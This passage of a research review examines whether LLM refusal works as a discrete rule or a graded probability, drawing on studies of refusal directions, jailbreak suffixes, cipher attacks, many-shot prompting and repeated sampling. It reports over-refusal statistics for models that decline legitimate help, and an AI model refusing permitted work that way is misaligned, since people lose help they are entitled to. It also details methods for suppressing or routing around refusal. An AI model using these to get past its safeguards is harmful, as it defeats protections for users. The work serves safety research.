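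The claim is that training produces a learned detector joined to a refusal routine. The detector is an internal quantity that is high for requests the model treats as harmful and low for others, and the routine is whatever turns a high value into a refusal. A jailbreak could get past this mechanism by keeping the value low for a harmful request, by stopping a high value from reaching the routine, or by giving the model a reason to comply that outweighs the high value. Only the last resembles the contest between probabilities that the probability view describes.

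### Safety training that covers less than the model can do

The idea that a jailbreak gets around safety training goes back to the first systematic study of jailbreaks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the two families that NIST now lists, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested about thirty jailbreak methods on 32 harmful prompts taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 gave harmful help on 3% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 on none. For each prompt, at least one of the attacks worked on each model.

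The competing-objectives account is close to the probability view, since it holds that following instructions and refusing can conflict. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable opening, and it succeeded on 22% of prompts. When the required opening was a plain greeting, the rate was 6%, so the content of the opening mattered.

Mismatched generalisation fits the rule view better. It arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Wei and colleagues put the prompts into a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly failed to make sense of them, with 91% of its answers too unclear to label and 3% harmful. GPT-4 gave harmful help 34% of the time because it was capable enough to read the encoding, which its safety training didn't cover.

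They concluded that scale alone would fix neither problem. A larger model learns more formats, all of which safety training has to cover, and the conflict between objectives is built into the training objective. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The behaviour of one of these old models, Claude v1.3, looks especially rule-like. It resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless control request under the same role-play. It seems to have reacted to the form of the prompt, as a crude detector would. However, Wei and colleagues saw only the models' outputs and acknowledged that their evidence about the cause was indirect.

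In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of small models trained on an invented language. Each instruction combined a task with something to perform it on, and the combination determined whether it was unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training then taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal.

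The researchers compared one layer's weights before and after safety training. If $W$ is the matrix of weights beforehand, $\Delta W$ the change, and $a$ the vector of activations entering the layer, the trained layer computes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W a + \Delta W a$$

The equation holds by definition. In the experiments, the second term was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. The change in weights also pushed activations in directions that the original weights hardly used, so safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. For successful jailbreaks, the second term was again close to zero, so the layer's output was close to $Wa$, almost exactly what it had computed before safety training. The stronger the attack, the more its activations resembled those of safe inputs.

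On this account, "bypass" means that an input escapes the small, specialised change to the weights that produces refusal. Jain and colleagues confirmed the clustering in two Llama chat models, but their main jailbreak results come from the synthetic models, in which refusal was a single token by design. They also examined only successful attacks.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

The best-known evidence for the rule view comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), and their developers had used two broad kinds of safety training, based on preferences and on examples.

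For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at many layers and positions. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set with the least effect on other behaviour. They then tested it in two ways on new instructions.

The first test was whether refusal depends on the direction. Given 100 harmful instructions, the unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the component along the direction from the activations lowered refusal rates, and the models produced answers that a separate safety classifier labelled unsafe. The second test was whether the direction is enough to produce refusal. Adding it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions made them refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B normally listed three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction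 added it refused on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing the direction left most other abilities intact. For the largest models in each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to those a model might refuse.

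These results match the rule view's main prediction. A disposition to refuse that was spread thinly over the whole network would have been harder to remove. The results held in every model tested.

This evidence has limits. The researchers picked each direction because it worked, and they describe the result as an existence proof. They also say it is unclear what the directions represent. They built each one by comparing harmful instructions, which the models refused, with harmless ones, which the models answered, so it could represent "harm" or "danger" as well as refusal. Later experiments have tried to separate these possibilities, and other researchers have since found several directions that affect refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that removing a direction worked less reliably in models that write out a chain of thought, and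 noticeably damaged their general abilities.

### What a jailbreak does to the direction

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether a jailbreak works through the refusal direction, using Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models. They added an adversarial suffix, an optimised string, to the end of the request.

The researchers took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one by itself, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix served as a control, since adding any text might have changed the activations. They then measured how closely the activation at the last token of the prompt lined up with the refusal direction.

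The alignment was very high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random suffix. The adversarial suffix reduced it sharply, to about the level seen with harmless instructions. So the adversarial suffix largely removed the usual refusal signal, rather than leaving it in place and outweighing it with something else.

The researchers also found a likely cause in the model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed less to the direction. This is consistent with a harm detector that fails because its input comes from the wrong part of the prompt.

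The experiment tested one suffix on one small model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same kind of decline for jailbreak prompts and concluded that jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. Both results are correlational, because neither experiment restored the signal while the jailbreak was still in the prompt.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* comes close to doing that. That 2026 paper studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model built without attention heads, in which a refusal direction was also readable. A probe checked each prompt for harm, and when it found some, the experimenters amplified the refusal direction throughout the answer. They used 200 harmful prompts for each of three kinds of jailbreak:

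| Kind of jailbreak | Attack success before | After amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated opening | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Role-play with a persona | 81.5% | 30.0% |

This defence is impressive, but its success is limited evidence about how jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so amplifying it during a jailbreak could produce refusals however the jailbreak worked. A fairer test would restore the direction only to the strength it has when the same request appears without the jailbreak.

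### Looking for the detector and the routine

Frank ran a test of this fairer kind in *How Alignment Routes* (2026), while searching for the parts of a model that connect detection to refusal. Frank had already argued in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) that recognising a topic doesn't decide what a model does about it. In four models, simple probes could identify politically sensitive questions about China with at least 93.8% accuracy. Yet the models had learned to respond differently. Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of the questions with propaganda, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers to 88%.

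The later study traced that connection in three models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using both political questions and harmful requests. In each model, Frank found an attention head partway through the network that acted as a gate. Heads in later layers, which Frank calls amplifiers, strengthened the signal towards refusal. Disabling the gate reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. This is unusually direct evidence for a detector joined to a routine, because the experiment shows that later parts depend on an earlier one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar division in a multilingual model. It places harm detection in the middle layers and the writing of the refusal in late ones, along nearly perpendicular directions.

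Frank then disguised the requests with a simple cipher, explained within the prompt. The signal available for detection fell by 66% in Qwen, 70% in Gemma and 88% in Phi, and the models mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode. In Phi, Frank kept the cipher but replaced the activation of the gate, a small part of the model, with the one it had produced for the same request in plain text. An automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 answers, compared with none under the cipher alone.

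The same replacement restored no refusals in Qwen, but there was little to restore. By the same automated check, Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text. Nobody checked the Phi labels by hand. Frank also does not establish whether the models had decoded the disguised requests by the time the gate acted. In Phi, the signal rose again in later layers, too late for the gate to use. A detector that acts before the model has decoded the request would fail in the same way.

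Other studies suggest, without using jailbreaks, that refusal depends on a small part of the model. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) disabled 3,000 of roughly 261,000 connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chosen because they contributed to the refusal direction. On 64 harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7, while disabling random sets of connections barely changed the log-odds. The researchers then restored the component along the refusal direction at one layer, a single number at each position in the prompt. This raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

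Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for refusal circuits in models that had not yet had safety training. Such models already refuse some harmful requests, presumably because their training data contains many refusals. In three of them, removing sets of neurons that made up less than 1% of the model cut the refusal rate to between 0% and 0.6%. The share of requests that got harmful help rose from between 33% and 48% to between 88% and 91%, while removing random neurons had a much smaller effect. If that is right, safety training can build on a refusal routine that already exists.

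Yu and colleagues also report that each small circuit refused 100% of a new set of harmful requests with the other candidate neurons switched off. A circuit that could only print a stock refusal would also score 100%, so the result is good evidence for a routine that produces refusals, but not for a detector of harmful requests. Repeated searches also found circuits that shared only about a quarter of their components, so none of them is the model's only refusal circuit.

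### Stock refusals and blind refusals

The outputs of some models also suggest a refusal routine. Li and colleagues collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Most of the rest differed only slightly. Two Llama 3.1 models had their own stock sentences. Requests for very different kinds of harm led to the same words, as if the details of a request stopped affecting the output once the model was going to refuse.

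A probability distribution can produce the same refusal repeatedly too, if training on many similar refusals has concentrated it on one sentence. Newer models also vary their wording more. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, but across all 16 models the figure was 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals. A separate routine could still decide whether newer models refuse, but their wording is no longer much evidence of that.

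Refusal that ignores good reasons to help would be another sign of a routine. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) looked for this in 18 model configurations from seven families. They generated 1,290 short cases in which someone asks for help getting round a rule. In most cases the rule was indefensible, for instance because it was applied retroactively or imposed by an illegitimate authority. One example is a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. A control group of cases involved rules that deserved to be followed.

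The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade indefensible rules, counting sympathetic replies that gave no usable advice. Danger explains only part of this, because the models still declined in 59.6% of the cases that a separate check judged free of hazardous information. An AI judge found that 56.5% of the refusals discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

This is what we would expect if any rule-breaking triggered a refusal routine that the model's moral reasoning could not affect. However, the 56.5% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers concluded that the judge reported engagement too often. The refusals also depended partly on whether there was a good reason to break the rule. Models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade indefensible rules and with 4.2% of the controls. Pooled over all the models, a good reason raised the log-odds of helping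 by about 2. Such a reason seems to count in favour of helping but usually isn't enough, although a refusal routine that triggers in some cases and not in others could produce the same averages.

The most restrictive configuration, a small version of GPT-5.4, helped in 7.7% of the indefensible cases, while Grok 4 helped in 58.0%. Grok 4 also helped in a third of the controls, so it was more permissive overall rather than better at telling the cases apart.

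A refusal detector responds to more than a list of alarming words, but what it detects may be cruder than actual harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model still refused every harmful prompt after the researchers removed the trigger words, but also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded frightening.

### Separate does not mean all-or-nothing

The experiments so far give good evidence that refusal, at least in many chat models, passes through a fairly compact part of the network. Proponents of the rule view usually also claim that this part works like a switch. Separability doesn't establish that, because a component can be distinct and necessary but still work by degrees, as a dimmer does in a lighting circuit.

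Write $s$ for the size of the component along the refusal direction, and suppose that it acts on refusal in the simplest graded way:

$$\text{log-odds of refusal} = a + b\,s$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $b$ positive. If $a$ is well below zero, removing the component ends refusal and adding enough of it makes the model refuse anything. This accounts for both of Arditi and colleagues' main results without a switch. A real switch would have produced much the same results, because they used greedy decoding, which would have made each answer flip abruptly even without one.

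Experiments that vary the size of an intervention mostly suggest that refusal changes by degree rather than switching on or off. Jain and colleagues multiplied the weight change from safety training by different amounts. As they increased the multiple, safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, and going beyond the original change made one of their models harder to jailbreak. Frank gradually weakened the detection signal for questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, and the refusal rate fell steadily from 100% to zero. In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's experiments, removing the refusal component at one layer took the average log-odds of refusal to −4.1, or about one refusal in 59. Removing it at every layer took them to −12.6, or about one in 310,000, a further drop that would not have occurred if the first removal had already switched refusal off.

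Frank's search for a gate supports the same conclusion. In Phi, human reviewers counted 33 refusals out of 33 before any intervention and 32 after Frank disabled the gate head. Refusals fell to 8 only when Frank intervened on ten heads across several layers. Frank therefore describes the gate as a trigger and "not a self-contained refusal mechanism".

Still, a graded response to an experimenter's intervention doesn't prove that refusal is graded in ordinary use, because the experimenter can set the component to values that real prompts seldom produce. Jain and colleagues found that safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters. In the suffix experiment, the harmful instructions kept a strong signal with a random suffix and lost most of it with the adversarial one. If nearly all prompts produce either a high value or a low one, a graded mechanism will behave like a rule in practice. A jailbreak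 that moved a request from one cluster to the other would then look like a bypass, even if weakening the signal gradually would have made refusal gradually less likely.

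## Does the harmful answer already have probability before any attack?

One way to test whether refusal is an all-or-nothing rule is to sample many responses to the same unaltered harmful request. Under such a rule, a model that refuses once would refuse every time. If safety training only suppresses harmful answers, the model should sometimes comply. Almost any answer has some probability, so the test depends on whether compliance is common enough to measure and how much its rate varies between requests.

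### Ten thousand answers to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times by sampling at temperature 1. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

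| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

That is an increase from 5 requests to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples, as Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request but less safe after 1,000.

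Large increases like these don't require large probabilities. If each answer independently has probability $p$ of being harmful, then $N$ answers are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance per answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
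| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

Ten thousand samples will usually reveal a failure rate of one in 10,000, but will almost always miss a rate of one in a million. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests. The true failure rate for each of those requests could be anywhere from about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence) down to a rate so low that nobody would ever see a failure.

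### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose a model always refuses, but the judge wrongly labels one refusal in 10,000 as harmful. After 10,000 samples, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

The Olmo-3-7B result reduces this worry somewhat, because if the judge's error rate were uniform and above about one in 50,000, it would have produced more apparent failures than the 17.9% in the table. The judge could still make more mistakes with other models, especially if their stray answers are less coherent.

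Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They gave Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 unaltered harmful requests and sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8. In a separate test with one answer per request, all three of their automated methods had found no harmful answers at all. With 100 answers, the methods disagreed widely about how many requests had produced at least one:

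- Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a familiar refusal phrase, gave 100%.
- A trained classifier gave 80%.
- A language model following written criteria gave 50%.

One of the researchers also read the answers and informally estimated the figure at about 42%. Some answers that passed the automated checks were incoherent text containing words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes come from suppressed harmful answers or from sampling producing more nonsense that a judge mistakes for harmful answers, though they think the 42% and 50% figures suggest real suppression.

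Their sampling settings make nonsense a less complete explanation. The model drew each token from at most the 40 most likely candidates, with a further top-p cut at 0.9, which excluded the far tail of the distribution. However, the settings also penalised repeated tokens, which changes the model's own probabilities.

Keyword matching and the language-model judge disagree more when attacks produce unusual answers. Across three models, attacks using less widely spoken languages had a 96.0% success rate when scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% when scored by the judge. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

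Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the judges' inconsistency in a larger experiment with fewer samples per request. Larsen gave 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights and sampled each request 20 times across four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

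Some of those label changes came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text in all five greedy runs, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error therefore inflates the counts, but substantial instability remains after those disagreements are removed.

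The instability was also concentrated in particular subjects. In Larsen's rough sorting by keyword, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Llama 3.1 8B gave consistently labelled answers to 68% of all the requests. This consistency could reflect a refusal rule or hide rare failures, since 20 refusals in a row rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%. Angell and colleagues used a different set of requests and found many failures in the same model at much lower rates.

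### Estimating chances too small to count

Counting failures is impractical when they are very rare, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating small probabilities. They altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, mainly by partly removing its refusal direction. They then sampled from the altered model and corrected their estimates for the alteration.

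Let $P(x)$ be the original model's probability of response $x$, and $Q(x)$ the altered model's. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge counts the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing $k$ responses from the altered model, the estimate for the original is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

In an invented example, the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries, and the altered one gives the same answers a thousand times as often. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 harmful answers. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/1,000 to offset the increase, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives about 0.0001, the original rate.

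The method works because the altered model's probabilities cancel. On average, response $x$ contributes $Q(x)\times P(x)/Q(x)\times h(x)$, which equals $P(x)h(x)$. If the altered model can never produce a harmful response that the original can, that response will never appear in the sample and the estimate will omit its probability. Angell and colleagues therefore require the altered model to give positive probability to every response the original can produce, a condition called shared support. One way they ensure this is by mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's.

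A mismatch in the other direction does no such damage. If the altered model writes a response that the original could never write, $P(x)$ is zero, so the response gets zero weight. Provided the probabilities are accurate, the weights therefore remove from the measurement any harmfulness that the researchers created by altering the model.

For most requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered model agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples of the original. Much rarer failures have no direct counts to check the estimates against. Even if the altered model can produce every answer the original can, it may seldom produce the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give, and most estimates will then be too low. An estimate such as 5 × 10⁻¹² is best read as "far too rare to observe" rather than as a precise rate.

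### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a method that takes less compute, which let them test the effect of rewording a request. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them better attacks. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests related to biological threats, leaving 309 requests.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. These examples compare the original request with whichever of its 25 paraphrases had the highest estimated probability. The last three rows are for the same request.

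| Model | Original | Highest paraphrase | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | +19.5 |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | +12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | +8.3 |

These are the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so they partly reflect luck, but direct sampling confirmed the effect. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. With the paraphrase, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

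This is hard to explain with a rule that responds to what a request means, because the paraphrases mostly kept the meaning. One published paraphrase does make the request milder by leaving out the person's admission that they are trying to trick someone. But ordinary requests vary in small ways like this, and these differences moved the log-odds of harm by amounts one might have expected only from a deliberate attack.

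A crude detector that depends on wording would also be sensitive to paraphrase. But if it were all-or-nothing, one might expect each version of a request to produce either almost no harmful answers or mostly harmful ones. Rates of 0.0015 and 0.19 fit a graded influence better, though they aren't conclusive, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give an answer too vague for the judge to count as harmful.

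### When requests have different failure rates

The formula for repeated attempts applies to a single request. Using one average value of $p$ for a whole collection of requests gives badly misleading predictions, because the model gives a harmful answer to some requests almost immediately and to others hardly ever.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let $p$ vary according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, so a small α puts many requests close to zero. (Here α and β are only the parameters of this distribution.) Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over it gives the expected share of requests that have produced no harmful answer after $N$ attempts:

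$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. $C$ is the first of the two ratios and doesn't depend on $N$. The approximation on the right is a power law.

The power law follows from the distribution of $p$ near zero. After $N$ attempts, the model has given a harmful answer to nearly every request with $p$ well above $1/N$ and to almost none with $p$ well below it. The requests still without a harmful answer are therefore roughly those with $p$ below $1/N$. Near zero the density of $p$ behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, whose integral up to $1/N$ is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

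If α = 0.3 and β = 2, which are close to the values Feng and colleagues fitted for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the average chance of success per attempt is 13%.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 13% chance | Chances follow the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 75% | 44% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 93% |

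The right-hand curve flattens because the easy requests are jailbroken first, leaving the hard ones. With α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests not yet jailbroken. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a smaller α makes the risk grow more slowly, although they write at one point that a small α means rapidly growing risk.

The statistical model was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three types of automated attack, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test in 9 of the 12 combinations. All these data come from jailbreak prompts, so they support the calculations for repeated attempts but don't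 show that plain requests follow the same distribution.

The Beta model also assumes that every request has some chance of producing a harmful answer. It gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, so every request must eventually fail. If a true rule made some requests immune, the curve would level off below 100%. In practice the two curves can look nearly identical. If the Olmo-3-7B result lay on a power law with $C$ close to 1, then α would be about 0.02, and ten times as many samples would raise the share of failed requests from 18% to only about 22%. If the remaining requests were immune, the share would stay at 18%. A small amount of judge error could hide that difference.

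### Could a refusal rule leak?

Randomness in a model's answers comes almost entirely from sampling tokens. Small numerical differences between runs have little effect. Larsen found that a single greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five greedy answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. A supporter of the rule view could still say that refusals sometimes fail because the gate is unreliable, but that unreliability can't come mainly from the gate's initial processing of the prompt.

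The gate could instead be leaky. It would detect harm reliably and push the model strongly towards refusal, but leave a small probability that the response begins some other way. Sampling could then occasionally produce the start of an answer, which the model goes on to complete.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of something like this in seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B from 2026. A simple probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996, where AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen accepted one.

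Sampling could still undo the refusal. In ten samples at temperature 2, models gave at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. These figures exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. The prompts included harmless ones that the models had refused needlessly, and an answer that isn't a refusal doesn't necessarily contain harmful help. Temperature 2 also halves the differences between token scores, which would raise a one in 1,000 chance to about 3% in a choice between two tokens.

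Qwen2.5-7B usually still refused when sampling changed the opening words of its answer. On a set of prompts the model had refused, 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy wording within four tokens. Yet about 93% of samples on that dataset were still refusals, so most of the departures must have led to a refusal too. What the network had computed from the prompt kept influencing the answer after the usual opening was gone.

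A leaky gate therefore explains why failures occur, but it explains less well why their rate varies so much. If the gate suppressed harmful answers equally strongly whenever it detected harm, every request that triggered it should produce a harmful answer at about the same rate. Angell and colleagues' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude between requests and between paraphrases of one request. To produce these differences, the gate would have to suppress some answers more strongly than others, which would make it a graded mechanism.

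### Newer and larger models

The five models that Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 times are all small by current standards, but the comparison of seven open models gives little reason to assume that larger models refuse more consistently. At temperature 2, the largest of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, kept only 84% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding on its worst dataset, the lowest figure in the comparison. The smaller Gemma-4-12B kept at least 94.9% on every dataset.

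Developers' safety reports for the leading commercial models often give the share of single responses that were harmless. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), whose single-turn tests assess one response to each request, reports a harmless rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that clearly broke the company's rules. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports a rate of 97.84% for that 2026 model.

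Such averages don't show how the failures are distributed across requests. In one extreme case, 2.16% of the requests always get harmful help and the rest never do, so sampling each request a hundred times would still find failures on only 2.16% of them. In the opposite case, every request has the same 2.16% chance of failing each time, and a hundred samples of each would find failures on 89% of them. A rule with a few gaps would look like the first case and uniform suppression like the second, but both would get the same score in a test that samples each request once.

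## Is the change gradual or sudden?

If refusal is a rule, it should hold as an attacker adds pressure and then fail suddenly, whereas if a jailbreak shifts probability within one distribution, refusal should become slightly less likely with each addition. Slowly strengthening an attack and measuring how the refusal rate falls therefore seems enough to settle the question.

Whether the change looks gradual or sudden is a weak test, because a steady rise in log-odds can produce a sharp jump in probability. The same rise in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Suppose an attack raises the log-odds of compliance steadily from −20 to +20. Going from 10% to 90% takes only 4.4 of those 40 units, so most of the visible change happens in about a ninth of the range. A plot of refusal rates alone would look like a switch, and under greedy decoding the model would go directly from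 refusing to complying, without even that narrow transition.

### Adding examples one at a time

Most of the evidence comes from prompts that contain many examples of unwanted behaviour, because researchers can increase the number of examples in steps. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested these prompts on several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. In their tests on Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently, which looks like a threshold.

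They also measured the probability that the models gave to harmful answers, which can reveal changes long before such an answer turns up in a sample. On average it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ sets the starting level, α sets how fast the examples take effect, and $K$ is a floor. With invented values of 10 for $C$, 0.5 for α and 0 for $K$, one example gives a probability of 0.005%, 16 examples give 8% and 256 give 54%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the left-hand side, and there is no threshold at which the attack starts to work.

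Safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt had no examples, but it did not reduce α, so examples remained as effective at raising their probability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that researchers can extend such curves to estimate how a model would respond to more examples than its context can hold.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a similar curve from Bayes' rule. The update is the one in the mixture theory, with a harmful task and a safe task in place of the two components. After $n$ examples, the log-odds of the harmful task are

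$$\log\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}+k\,n\,\log\frac{P_+}{P_-}$$

The ρs are the starting probabilities of the two tasks, the $P$s are the probabilities each task assigns to an example, and $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Each example raises the log-odds of the harmful task by the same amount, but the probability of harmful behaviour follows an S-shaped curve.

Arora and colleagues tested the law on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. It fitted about as well as three rival curves that do not assume Bayes' rule, and all four had average errors of 16% to 17%. The researchers therefore call their results compatible with Bayesian learning but do not claim to have proved it. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples. This matches Anil and colleagues'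 findings and the mixture theorem's account of how a jailbreak can overcome training.

In their experiments on small synthetic models, however, fine-tuning on good examples mostly changed the starting probabilities, while training on preferred and rejected outputs also changed what the models had learned about each task. All four curves fitted worse as this preference training went on.

### Examples and steering together

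Bigelow and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes/no questions already answered as a particular persona would answer them, while steering the model's activations towards or away from that persona. The questions came from five sets of 1,000, each about a different persona that a safety-trained model normally rejects: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, someone who holds that morality is empty, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers calculated the probability of the next answer directly from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", so neither random sampling nor greedy decoding could distort the results.

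Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

$$\text{log-odds}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

- $b$ is the starting point, with no examples and no steering. It is well below zero for a persona that the model resists.
- $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$ is how much each unit of it adds.
- $N$ is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count as evidence.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose their force. (It isn't the α that stood for the weight of the bad component in the mixture theory.) If α is 0, every example counts equally, and if it is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

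The last term comes from the power law. If the $n$th example adds about $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ to the log-odds, then $N$ examples together add

$$\int_0^N A\,n^{-\alpha}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$$

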